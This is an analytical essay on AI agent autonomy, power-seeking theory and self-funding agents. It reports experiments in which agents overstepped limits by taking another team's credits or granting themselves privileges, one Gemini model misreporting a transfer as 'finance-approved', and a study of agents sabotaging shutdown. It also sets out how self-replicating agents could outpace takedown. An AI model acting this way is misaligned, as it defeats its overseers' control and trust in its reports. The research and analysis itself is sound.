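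Gwern would object to drawing a line between what happens inside the computer and what happens outside it. Many drivers follow Google Maps' routes, which changes the traffic it predicts. A system that took its own influence into account could predict more accurately. Scientist AI's designers deliberately give up some of this advantage by having it predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast.

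### When the best plan is to use the AI

A tool's own advice could also lead people to turn it into an agent. Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes a user who asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with her money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of her resources, and may be the most capable one. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to let the AI pursue it directly, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

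The argument does not depend on deception. Suppose a small retailer asks an AI tool for the cheapest way to answer 2,000 customer emails a week. Hiring staff would cost £1,000, and letting the AI send the replies would cost £20. A tool that honestly ranks the options by cost will put the AI first. The retailer can follow the reasoning, and she may be right to accept the recommendation.

Armstrong adds that the plan need not be so explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that makes the AI an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult it constantly and always do what it recommends. With badly chosen preferences, the AI might also conceal this part of the plan. (Whether an AI would seek power or money for its own purposes is a separate question.)

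Commenters on Armstrong's post raised two useful objections. One was that a limited instruction protects the user, because an AI told to make a million paperclips and stop would have no reason to become an agent that never stops. But as someone replied, an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. The other objection was that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, does not give directions to Timbuktu. This is a good answer for narrow tools like Google Maps, which only searches over roads and so cannot suggest that the driver hand it control of the car. But a general language model can easily suggest using an AI agent, and a Scientist AI could do the same if a user asked which of several plans would probably work best.

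Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more like an agent when each small change "seems like a good idea at the time". This is closer to what has happened than a tool recommending its own release. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code.

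### How much people let agents do

Users of Claude Code also give it more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn approvals off.

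The experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions the users missed.

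The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic suspects existing models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

Human involvement was still common in agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. In a sample of nearly a million individual actions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, where step-by-step approval is least practical. A Claude model made these classifications without access to any checks that took place outside the records. Having a human in the loop "in some way" can also include much weaker supervision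 than approving every action.

By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. On 14 August, Anthropic made its automated checker the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The checker allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest, and the agent then tries another way or asks the user. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, gives Gwern's economic reason for the change, that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the checker complete about 25% more code changes, although the keenest adopters may have been more productive anyway.

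The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the checker would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and he wanted more independent evidence that it can stop attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. He preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which would limit what an agent can do but spare its user the prompts.

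By September 2026, AI was completing 91.3% of the code changes at Google DeepMind, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code into a shared project counted as fully autonomous, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI self-improvement. Fully autonomous requests were those that had needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people had to set the direction, correct the work repeatedly or rewrite important parts by hand. The company's October safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that humans remained involved and the whole process had not sped up significantly.

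In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was describing AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) had reported that people across the industry were still choosing the research goals.

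The 88% figure is good evidence that DeepMind's engineers still direct the work, but weak evidence that they use AI as a tool, because people can direct nearly all of an agent's work while approving hardly any of its individual actions. An engineer who gives an agent four instructions in an afternoon falls within the 88%, even if the agent edits files and runs tests hundreds of times between those instructions without asking her.

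### The case that control is good business

In Drexler's model, separate AI services could together match the abilities of a general-purpose agent, which implies that people who avoid such agents need not give up much. The way people use Claude Code partly supports this. They mostly give it short, limited jobs, and it stops when it finishes. Drexler could reasonably count it as a service, even though it takes actions that nobody has approved. People have kept jobs limited more than they have kept the requirement that a person carry out or approve each action.

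The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still consider "normal" technologies. They present this view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI. They expect people to stay in control partly because poorly controlled systems are bad business. An agent that deletes a customer's database can easily cost a company more than the agent saved in wages.

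They also expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption and people's later adaptation to them. Language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. He stresses the large gap between models and products, and argues that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful. Anthropic's data from early 2026 fit this view well. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

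The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Slow adoption gives people more time to establish control over AI, but it does not show that they will succeed.

The business argument is stronger, at least where harm falls quickly and visibly on the company that runs the agent, and weaker where the harm is rare or falls on somebody else. It also gives companies a reason to want some kind of control, though not necessarily human approval. The payroll software company Gusto adopted Anthropic's checker because its engineers, tired of prompts, were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. A model graded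 the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the comparison is only suggestive. But a company that believed it would have a safety reason, as well as a financial one, to stop asking people for approval. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the market punishes poorly controlled AI, tools could still lose to agents supervised by other software.

### The 2012 prediction

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". This was partly advice and partly a forecast, and for some years the forecast looked good. The chatbots that made language models famous were tools by his definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that from 2023 to 2025 the company's staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied them into their text editors. Agents that edited whole files came next. Anthropic now has agents that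 run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, one commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. The evidence since then favours Gwern more strongly. In software, where the evidence is best, a major developer has made acting without approval the default. In most other fields, agents are still too new to show who was right.

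Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate calculating a plan from executing it. But this also made agents easy to build, since a developer with a good tool only had to add the execution step.

Gwern's economic argument has held up better than the capability argument. Language models gained much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed collection of text, without running their own experiments. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after this training. Agents have spread largely because people did not want to copy, paste and click "OK" all day.

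AI is most likely to remain a tool where decisions are few, high-stakes and hard to undo. Even after changing its default, Anthropic recommended that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

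## Whether an autonomous AI would seek money and resources for itself

People have turned AI tools into agents mainly to save time, a reason that doesn't depend on what the AI systems are inclined to do. An agent might also start earning money or gathering computing power without anyone asking it to. Its operator would then have a system that was harder to stop and was pursuing something the operator had not chosen.

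### Four possible causes

Suppose a museum runs an agent that catalogues old photographs, and the agent starts selling prints online without anyone at the museum asking it to.

Perhaps the director told the agent a year earlier to raise revenue wherever it could, and then forgot the instruction. Profit is then a standing goal, and selling prints is a new way to pursue it. Or the agent may need money for something else, such as extra computing power to finish the catalogue sooner. Money is then an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it helps with another goal.

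The sales could also be a trained habit. If developers trained the agent on simulated tasks that rewarded it for collecting credits, it might keep collecting money even when it has no use for it.

AI systems could also come to seek money through selection among many agents, in roughly the biological sense. If hundreds of museums ran similar agents and then cut their budgets, most of the agents would shut down, but the ones that happened to sell prints would still be running.

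These causes predict different behaviour, so investigators could in principle tell them apart.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Standing goal | The agent stops selling when the operator withdraws the instruction | An instruction to make money in the agent's prompt or records |
| Instrumental goal | The agent seeks money when it is short of funds for its task, and stops when money cannot help | Tests that differ only in whether money is useful |
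| Trained habit | The agent seeks money even when it is useless, mostly in situations that resemble its training | A comparison of the same model before and after training that rewarded acquisition |
| Selection | Individual agents stay the same, but earners make up a growing share of those still running | Records of which agents shut down and why |

An AI can seek money and resources for several reasons at once. For example, an agent whose standing goal is profit may also seek computing power because it helps make a profit. Most of the theoretical work is about AI seeking money as a means to other goals.

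### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including resources. The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2012, which he called instrumental convergence. His list of things that would help with almost any goal includes survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-improvement, better technology and more resources.

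The argument first assumes that the AI has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal. Gallow questions this assumption in *Instrumental Divergence*. Most technology works without wanting anything, and he asks why a system could not play chess, write emails and manage someone's finances in the same way. He still grants the assumption to examine the rest of the argument.

Bostrom also assumes that an intelligent system could have almost any final goal. If so, we could not infer from an AI's intelligence that it would share human values or be content with a modest budget.

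The remaining premise is that resources would improve the chances of achieving most goals in most situations. An AI that only wanted to calculate digits of π could calculate more of them with more computers. Bostrom concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue resources, whatever their final goals are.

Gallow objects that the conclusion does not follow. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. An AI that only wants to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible likewise has no reason to save money first, since that would delay the milk. Whether it makes sense for an agent to pursue something useful depends on how much time and effort that would take and what else the agent could be doing.

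An agent may also care about several things. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that most people who pursue money pursue only a moderate amount. To argue that instrumental convergence would lead to catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad thinks the leading arguments fail to show this.

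An agent could become financially independent of its operator with far less than that, since a few hundred pounds a month might pay for its servers. Thorstad's criticism is therefore weaker against the claim that some agents would seek an income than against the claim that they would seek to take over the world.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put part of the argument into mathematics. They define the power of a situation s as the average, over a range of possible goals, of how well a perfect agent could do from there:

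POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward that the agent would collect by acting perfectly from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over goals. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

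Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. The left button takes it to an end state, A, where it stays for ever. The right button takes it to a junction, where it can choose between three other end states, B, C and D. If its goal gives each end state a reward drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. A patient agent should press the left button only if A is the best, so the right button is optimal in three cases out of four.

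The right button also leads to more power. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

If A represents being switched off, most of these goals give the agent a reason to avoid it, even though none of them is about survival. If the right button represents having money to spend, most of the goals also give the agent a reason to get money.

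The theorem does not require random rewards. If a goal gives 10 points for A and nothing for the other three states, the agent should press the left button. Moving the 10 points from state to state produces four versions of this goal, and three of them favour the right button. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any goal, at least as many of its rearranged versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. This allows an even split, so the three-quarters figure applies only to this example.

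The proof applies under fairly strict conditions:

- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent acts perfectly and cares only about its average reward over the long run. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare A with the junction, and would be equally likely to prefer either.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, in the sense that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger.
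- The two sets do not overlap with each other or with the other outcomes that could be best for some goal.

The theorem also describes only where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. It favours the right button only because pressing the left one rules out B, C and D for good. If the agent could come back from A and choose again, it would lose little by pressing the left button first. Turner and colleagues therefore apply the result most confidently to shutdown, which is usually final. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turning down income, however, is rarely final, since an agent that sells no prints tonight can usually sell some tomorrow.

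### Counting goals

The three-in-four result depends on B, C and D being different from one another. If they were three identical warehouses, the agent would value them equally, and the right button would be better only half the time.

Thorstad bases an objection on this. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things like counting sheep. In the two-button example, suppose A becomes ten states that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts. By the same count, the left button is now optimal in ten cases out of thirteen. Designers could then make AI systems safe by adding many trivial options to the off switch, which seems absurd. A sensible agent would treat the ten states as more or less the same. But in that case, Thorstad argues, we can't predict much about what an agent will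 do from the number of states.

His other main objection is that training does not pick goals at random. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rob her, but he did not come close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list produces many more rearranged versions of him that favour crime, without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Developers similarly choose an AI's training data and rewards with some care, if imperfectly.

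Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem is most useful to someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals. Someone who knows how developers trained the agent has better evidence, but how reassuring that evidence is depends on how reliably training produces the goals developers intend.

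Real AI systems are also far from perfect at pursuing any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, covers decision-makers ranging from perfect to random, including some that learn from experience. Its argument applies to systems that are "retargetable", meaning that a change in their settings can redirect them towards many different outcomes. If more of those outcomes involve keeping options open than not, more of the settings will lead the system to keep its options open. Turner has since called perfect agents a misleading frame for thinking about AI alignment. The 2022 result does not assume perfection, but it still counts possible settings, and so does not show which settings training will produce.

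### Whether money is different

Gallow models random goals by assigning a random value to every way the world could turn out, then asks what a rational agent with those values would choose. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one brings in money.

In a series of choices, Gallow does find that an agent whose desires are chosen at random will lean towards actions that allow it more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. Each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, so it should wait on the first day in four cases out of five. The calculation is much the same as in the two-button example.

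But he denies that this is a bias towards resources or survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. A random agent leans towards roulette because it leads to more possible choices, but the number of possible choices is a poor measure of what most people mean by power.

Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, a reply to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent has a 60% chance of bringing about whichever one it prefers. With more money, it would have a 90% chance. The money helps no matter which outcome the agent prefers,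 so any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take the money if it is free.

Such an agent would also take a risk to get the money. If it cared about only one of the three outcomes, it would accept any chance below one in three of ending up with nothing, because two-thirds of 90% is 60%. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power plausibly help with almost every goal. The case that money is instrumentally convergent is therefore stronger than the case for most things an agent might acquire.

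Gallow would probably reply that free money, like free birthday candles, is valuable only in the sense that an agent with no use for it loses nothing by having it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the point in mathematical form. Gaining options without giving anything up can never lower the best result an agent can expect, but real resources require giving something up, and may bring constraints and risks. The museum's agent would have to spend time on orders and complaints that it could have spent on the catalogue.

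Tarsney largely agrees about these limits. Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and he proves that no single measure of power can both rank every pair of options and be one that all agents would tend to follow. For example, nobody could predict whether an agent would choose more money or a better reputation without knowing its goals. He expects the idea that agents tend to seek power to predict more about those with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

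*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the critics' objections do not refute the safety concern, but that its proponents must now show when agents seek resources, not just infer it from the usefulness of resources. The theory supports a limited prediction that an agent will tend to acquire money when money is easy to get, helps with its current goal and doesn't conflict with anything else it values. A low-paid clerk with access to petty cash meets the first two conditions, but most clerks do not steal, presumably because stealing conflicts with other things they value.

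### Whether long tasks require persistent goals

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI systems will come to have persistent goals as they get better at long tasks. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering back towards it whatever gets in the way, whether or not the system has feelings. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it keeps working towards checkmate however its opponent plays.

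Large projects always run into unplanned problems, so an AI that can finish them must be good at noticing obstacles and finding ways around them. Running out of money would be one such obstacle, though Soares's own example is a human who tries to switch the system off.

Soares also expects an AI to want a mix of things that went along with success during training, and not quite what its developers intended. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, but people ended up wanting good food, warm beds and admiring friends, and later invented contraception.

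His first claim is hard to deny, partly because his definition nearly guarantees it. He says it seems almost tautological. But the claim doesn't establish how long an AI would want something. A coding agent can spend an afternoon working around a hundred error messages, then stop as soon as its program passes the tests. An agent that earned money to keep itself running for years would need a goal that outlasted its assignments.

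A persistent agent can also treat rules as part of its task. An accountant may work all weekend to finish a company's accounts without seeing the law against forgery as another obstacle to overcome. Soares could reply that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably treat rules this way.

The claim about unintended wants needs separate support, and Soares says he gives even less argument for it. Thorstad discusses the best-known laboratory example, in which researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Money is useful for most goals, as the keys were for opening chests, so this is about as close as a simple game can come to showing a trained habit of acquiring resources.

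Thorstad doubts that a modern language model would make the same mistake, because it has learned from a very wide range of text and can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do halfway through a difficult job when a minor rule is in its way.

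### Agents with a shortcut available

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this more directly by giving ten language models seven ordinary office tasks in a simulated workplace. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut that broke the rules. The agent could discover the shortcut from the files and tools around it, but the prompt never suggested it.

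Three of the tasks involved money or computing power. In one, an online service was about to slow down because the team running it was short of credits. The agent could reduce the service's usage and ask for more credits, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use a higher-priority account that nobody had assigned to it. In the third, it could make an audit pass by transferring digital tokens into a restricted reserve.

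Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each task under eight conditions, three times for each model, which made 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. About 18 of the 86 were in conditions where the rules allowed it. The differences between conditions reveal more than the total:

| Condition (210 runs each) | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
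| The same, but the prompt calls the task critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps with the task | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it does not help | 0.5% |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure cannot succeed | 17.6% |

Agents almost never took an allowed shortcut that did not help them, as expected if they acquired things as a means to an end. An agent with a trained habit of acquisition should have kept taking credits even when they were useless. The test found very little sign of such a habit, though it cannot rule one out in other situations.

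Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records of all 86 runs and judged that in 83 of them the agent had taken the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, it had already tried the official procedure. When its team was 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and reported that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

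In 69 of the 83 runs, the agent opened the relevant policy, or another document describing the limits, before it crossed them. This counts somewhat against Thorstad's confidence in the moral understanding of language models, because an agent can break a rule to finish a job even after opening the document that states it. Some agents also misreported what they had done. For example, one of Google's Gemini models described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". But borrowing another department's credits is very far from the behaviour Thorstad was discussing, and he never claimed that these systems were perfect.

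Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. A tendency common to all goal-directed systems would not by itself explain this gap, so how developers train particular models evidently matters too.

### Agents in charge of a computer system

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for a wider range of unrequested behaviour in *SysAdmin*. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them routine administrative jobs, such as setting up secure logins or creating a user account. A model could do each job with the access it had, but it could also give itself more. For example, it might create the account and then quietly grant itself unlimited access without a password.

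An AI judge read the agents' commands and stated reasoning in 2,800 completed tasks and flagged 51 (1.8%) for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. After this correction, the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%. The average rate for acquiring resources was 0.87% before correction, but that category was much broader than money and included hoarding, collecting unnecessary data and exploring the network.

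Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and some of its behaviour looks more like confusion than ambition. It could see a list of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one it sometimes started the next without instructions, guessing from the title what to do.

Threatening the agents with termination did not make them seek more power. When the prompt's only warning was that they would be shut down if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests, the judge flagged 1% of tasks, compared with 2% without the threat. With 700 tasks in each condition, the difference is about seven tasks and could easily be chance. The threat did prompt Claude Opus 4.6 to go back and repair tasks it had failed earlier, stating that it wanted to get above 70%.

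These results also allow a rough test of Soares's idea, and they suggest that persistence and overreach go together to some extent. Azarm and colleagues found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took an agent 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of tasks that took five steps or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, the only model with a corrected rate of zero, tended to give up on hard tasks after four or five steps.

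However, the pattern held clearly within only two of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was easily confused. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more of its tasks than any other model, between 75% and 81% depending on the condition, and its power-seeking rate was about 1%. If competence automatically led to overreach, that rate should have been higher.

### How much depends on the prompt

Many earlier experiments had produced more alarming results, often with stronger prompting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which models frequently sabotaged attempts to shut them down while they were doing simple maths problems. A later analysis found that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour. In March 2026, Hopman and colleagues tested agents for several kinds of scheming, including acquiring resources. The agents rarely schemed in realistic situations, but how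 often they did so depended heavily on short passages in the prompt that encouraged the model to act more like an independent agent.

Small changes to a prompt can also reduce the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated some of their tests with the two Gemini models, again making the task impossible to finish by the official procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when the prompt included a reminder of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck worked equally well, which suggests that some agents broke the rules partly because they had no acceptable way to leave the task unfinished.

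Both teams studied short tasks in artificial settings. Azarm and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per task, which they suggest may be too few for power-seeking to develop. They also told their AI judge not to count routine use of administrator privileges; counting it would have raised the figures. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against reading their results as estimates of the risk in real use. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested with more capable ones.

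Neither experiment gave an agent a wallet it could keep. When an agent took another team's credits, it spent them on the service it was supposed to be running and gained nothing that would last beyond the task. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that agents acquire resources to finish a job, though at low and very uneven rates, and almost no evidence that they acquire resources just to have them.

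### Agents told to make money

An agent may seek money because somebody told it to, without any hidden motive. As a check on their method, Azarm and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges, expand its work beyond its assigned tasks and keep going when told to stop. The judge found power-seeking in all 40 runs, and human reviewers agreed.

An operator is unlikely to write instructions that blunt, but "increase revenue" is an ordinary request for a business system. The museum agent's operator would have approved of extra income in general, but might have objected to selling prints of photographs that someone else held the copyright to. The agent would be following the director's year-old request in a way the director never considered. This is the easiest cause of unrequested earning to explain and, for now, probably the most likely. Spore.fun's creators, for instance,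 designed its agents to raise the money for their own operation.

A standing goal of this kind also gives an agent reasons to seek other things that help it pursue that goal. More computing power might let it serve more customers, and staying switched on would help too. Whether it acted on those reasons would depend on the model and the situation, as it did in the experiments.

### Selection among agents

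Selection could make money-seeking agents common even if very few agents had any tendency to seek money. Suppose 1,000 agents are running, and ten of them happen to cover their own costs. Every month, operators stop paying for a fifth of the others still running. After one year, about 68 of the others are left, and the ten earners make up 13% of all running agents. After two years, fewer than five of the others are left, and earners make up about two-thirds of the total, even though no agent has changed its behaviour or goals.

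If people instead keep launching 200 operator-dependent agents a month, the number of dependent agents would stay at about 1,000, and the ten earners would remain around 1% of the total. Companies are deploying agents in large numbers, so selection is unlikely to change the overall mix much. It could matter more where agents can copy themselves or launch successors, as in Spore.fun, because the highest earners could also multiply the fastest.

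Selection could also leave a small group of agents running long after anyone had a use for them, including some whose owners had died. Even ten such agents in a thousand might be a problem if nobody was responsible for them. But all of this assumes that some agents can earn more than they cost to run. An agent that earns £80 a month and costs £100 a month to run shuts down like the others once its savings run out.

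## How an AI could pay for its own operation

An AI that pays its own way has finances much like those of a small business. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency for AI agents, puts them in one equation:

T(t + 1) = T(t) + R(t) − K(t).

An AI agent that funds its own operation needs a language model to choose each action and pays for every use. It stops when its savings and revenue can no longer cover its costs, so how long it can run depends on the price of computing. An agent with $2,600 in savings and costs of $260 a week could run for ten weeks without earning anything, but only for five if its costs doubled.

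### Breaking even

For an agent to fund itself, Qu and colleagues write, its expected revenue must at least equal its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

Inference means running the language model. Tools are paid software and data services, and hosting is rent for servers and storage. Transaction costs are fees for moving money, and retries are computing wasted on failed attempts.

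As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an agent spends $150 a week on inference, $30 on tools, $40 on hosting, $5 on transaction fees and $35 on retries, or $260 in total. Customers offer it 20 jobs a week at $100 each and pay only for work they accept. It could earn at most $2,000, so it breaks even if it succeeds on 260/2,000, or 13%, of the jobs. The required success rate changes with the price and the costs:

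| Price per job | Costs of $130 a week | Costs of $260 a week | Costs of $520 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 6.5% | 13% | 26% |
| $50 | 13% | 26% | 52% |
| $20 | 32.5% | 65% | Impossible |
| $10 | 65% | Impossible | Impossible |

An agent that fails at most of its work can still fund itself if the work pays well. But at $10 a job, an agent with costs of $260 would lose money even if it never failed.

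The cost of running an AI agent varies widely. Qu and colleagues cite the AI company MiniMax, which reports that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that rate, a week of continuous operation would cost about $168. Other agent software uses far more computing, and an agent can complete a task and still lose money on it. Qu and colleagues complain that few tests of AI agents measure both revenue and costs.

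Breaking even on average is also not enough to survive for long. At a 13% success rate, the agent in the example completes an average of 2.6 jobs a week, but it needs three to cover a week's costs. If each job succeeds or fails independently, it falls short in about half of all weeks and earns nothing in about 6% of them. Savings can carry it through bad weeks, but with no surplus on average, bad luck will eventually exhaust any fixed amount of savings.

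### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues use "self-sovereign agent" for a system that does more than cover its costs. They define it as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts online without needing people to stay involved. It has four properties:

- *Operational independence:* it does its work without a human overseeing it in real time.
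- *Resource autonomy:* it obtains and spends enough money or computing power to run without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence:* it can move or copy itself to other machines, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- *Adaptive capability:* it changes its strategies, tools or behaviour when conditions change.

They then describe four levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
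|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money and accounts | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Control its own funds and break even | The hosting company shuts down its machine, or a provider closes an account it needs |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Set up copies of itself on other machines | Companies remove copies faster than new ones appear, or its way of earning money stops working |
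| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies and code, and test the changes | Several companies or governments act together |

Even a Level 1 system is already an agent in Karnofsky's terms, and a self-funding agent is at Level 2.

An agent would not have to reach these levels in order. An agent running on stolen computing power could copy itself without earning anything, as computer worms have done for decades. The levels are more useful as a list of the people an agent depends on than as a forecast.

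Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility because the necessary parts already exist separately, but they also list serious obstacles. Small errors early in a long job can spread through the rest of it, and an agent that modifies itself can lose abilities. They assume that even a Level 4 agent keeps the overall objective its developer gave it, such as steady revenue, and changes only its methods. This assumption keeps their analysis manageable, and they accept that an agent that also rewrote its objectives would pose different and poorly understood problems.

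### Copying faster than others can remove the copies

At Level 3, what matters is whether the whole family of copies survives. Qu and colleagues express this as a race:

λ(spawn) > λ(takedown).

The number of running copies of an AI grows if new working copies appear faster than other people remove them. If new copies add 10% a week and hosting companies remove 8%, the number doubles in about eight months. If the companies remove 12%, it halves in about the same time.

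The condition leaves out whether the copies can earn enough to cover their costs. If the agent in the earlier example made one copy of itself and the two shared the same 20 jobs, their combined costs would be $520 a week, and to cover them they would have to succeed on 26% of the jobs instead of 13%. A group of agents can therefore survive every attempt to remove it and still run out of money.

The number of AI copies can also shrink even when its average growth rate is positive. Suppose the number grows by 10% a month for eleven months, and in the twelfth month a security update removes 95% of the copies. The average monthly change is 1.25%, but 100 copies at the start of the year have become about 14 by the end. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), natural selection favours the highest expected logarithmic growth, which gives such losses much more weight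 than a simple average does.

In that model, people also help to restore AI systems after a shock. If they mainly restore the ones that served them well, being useful to humans can be an advantage in the long run, even when it slows copying in normal times. The advantage shrinks if people also help systems that served only themselves.

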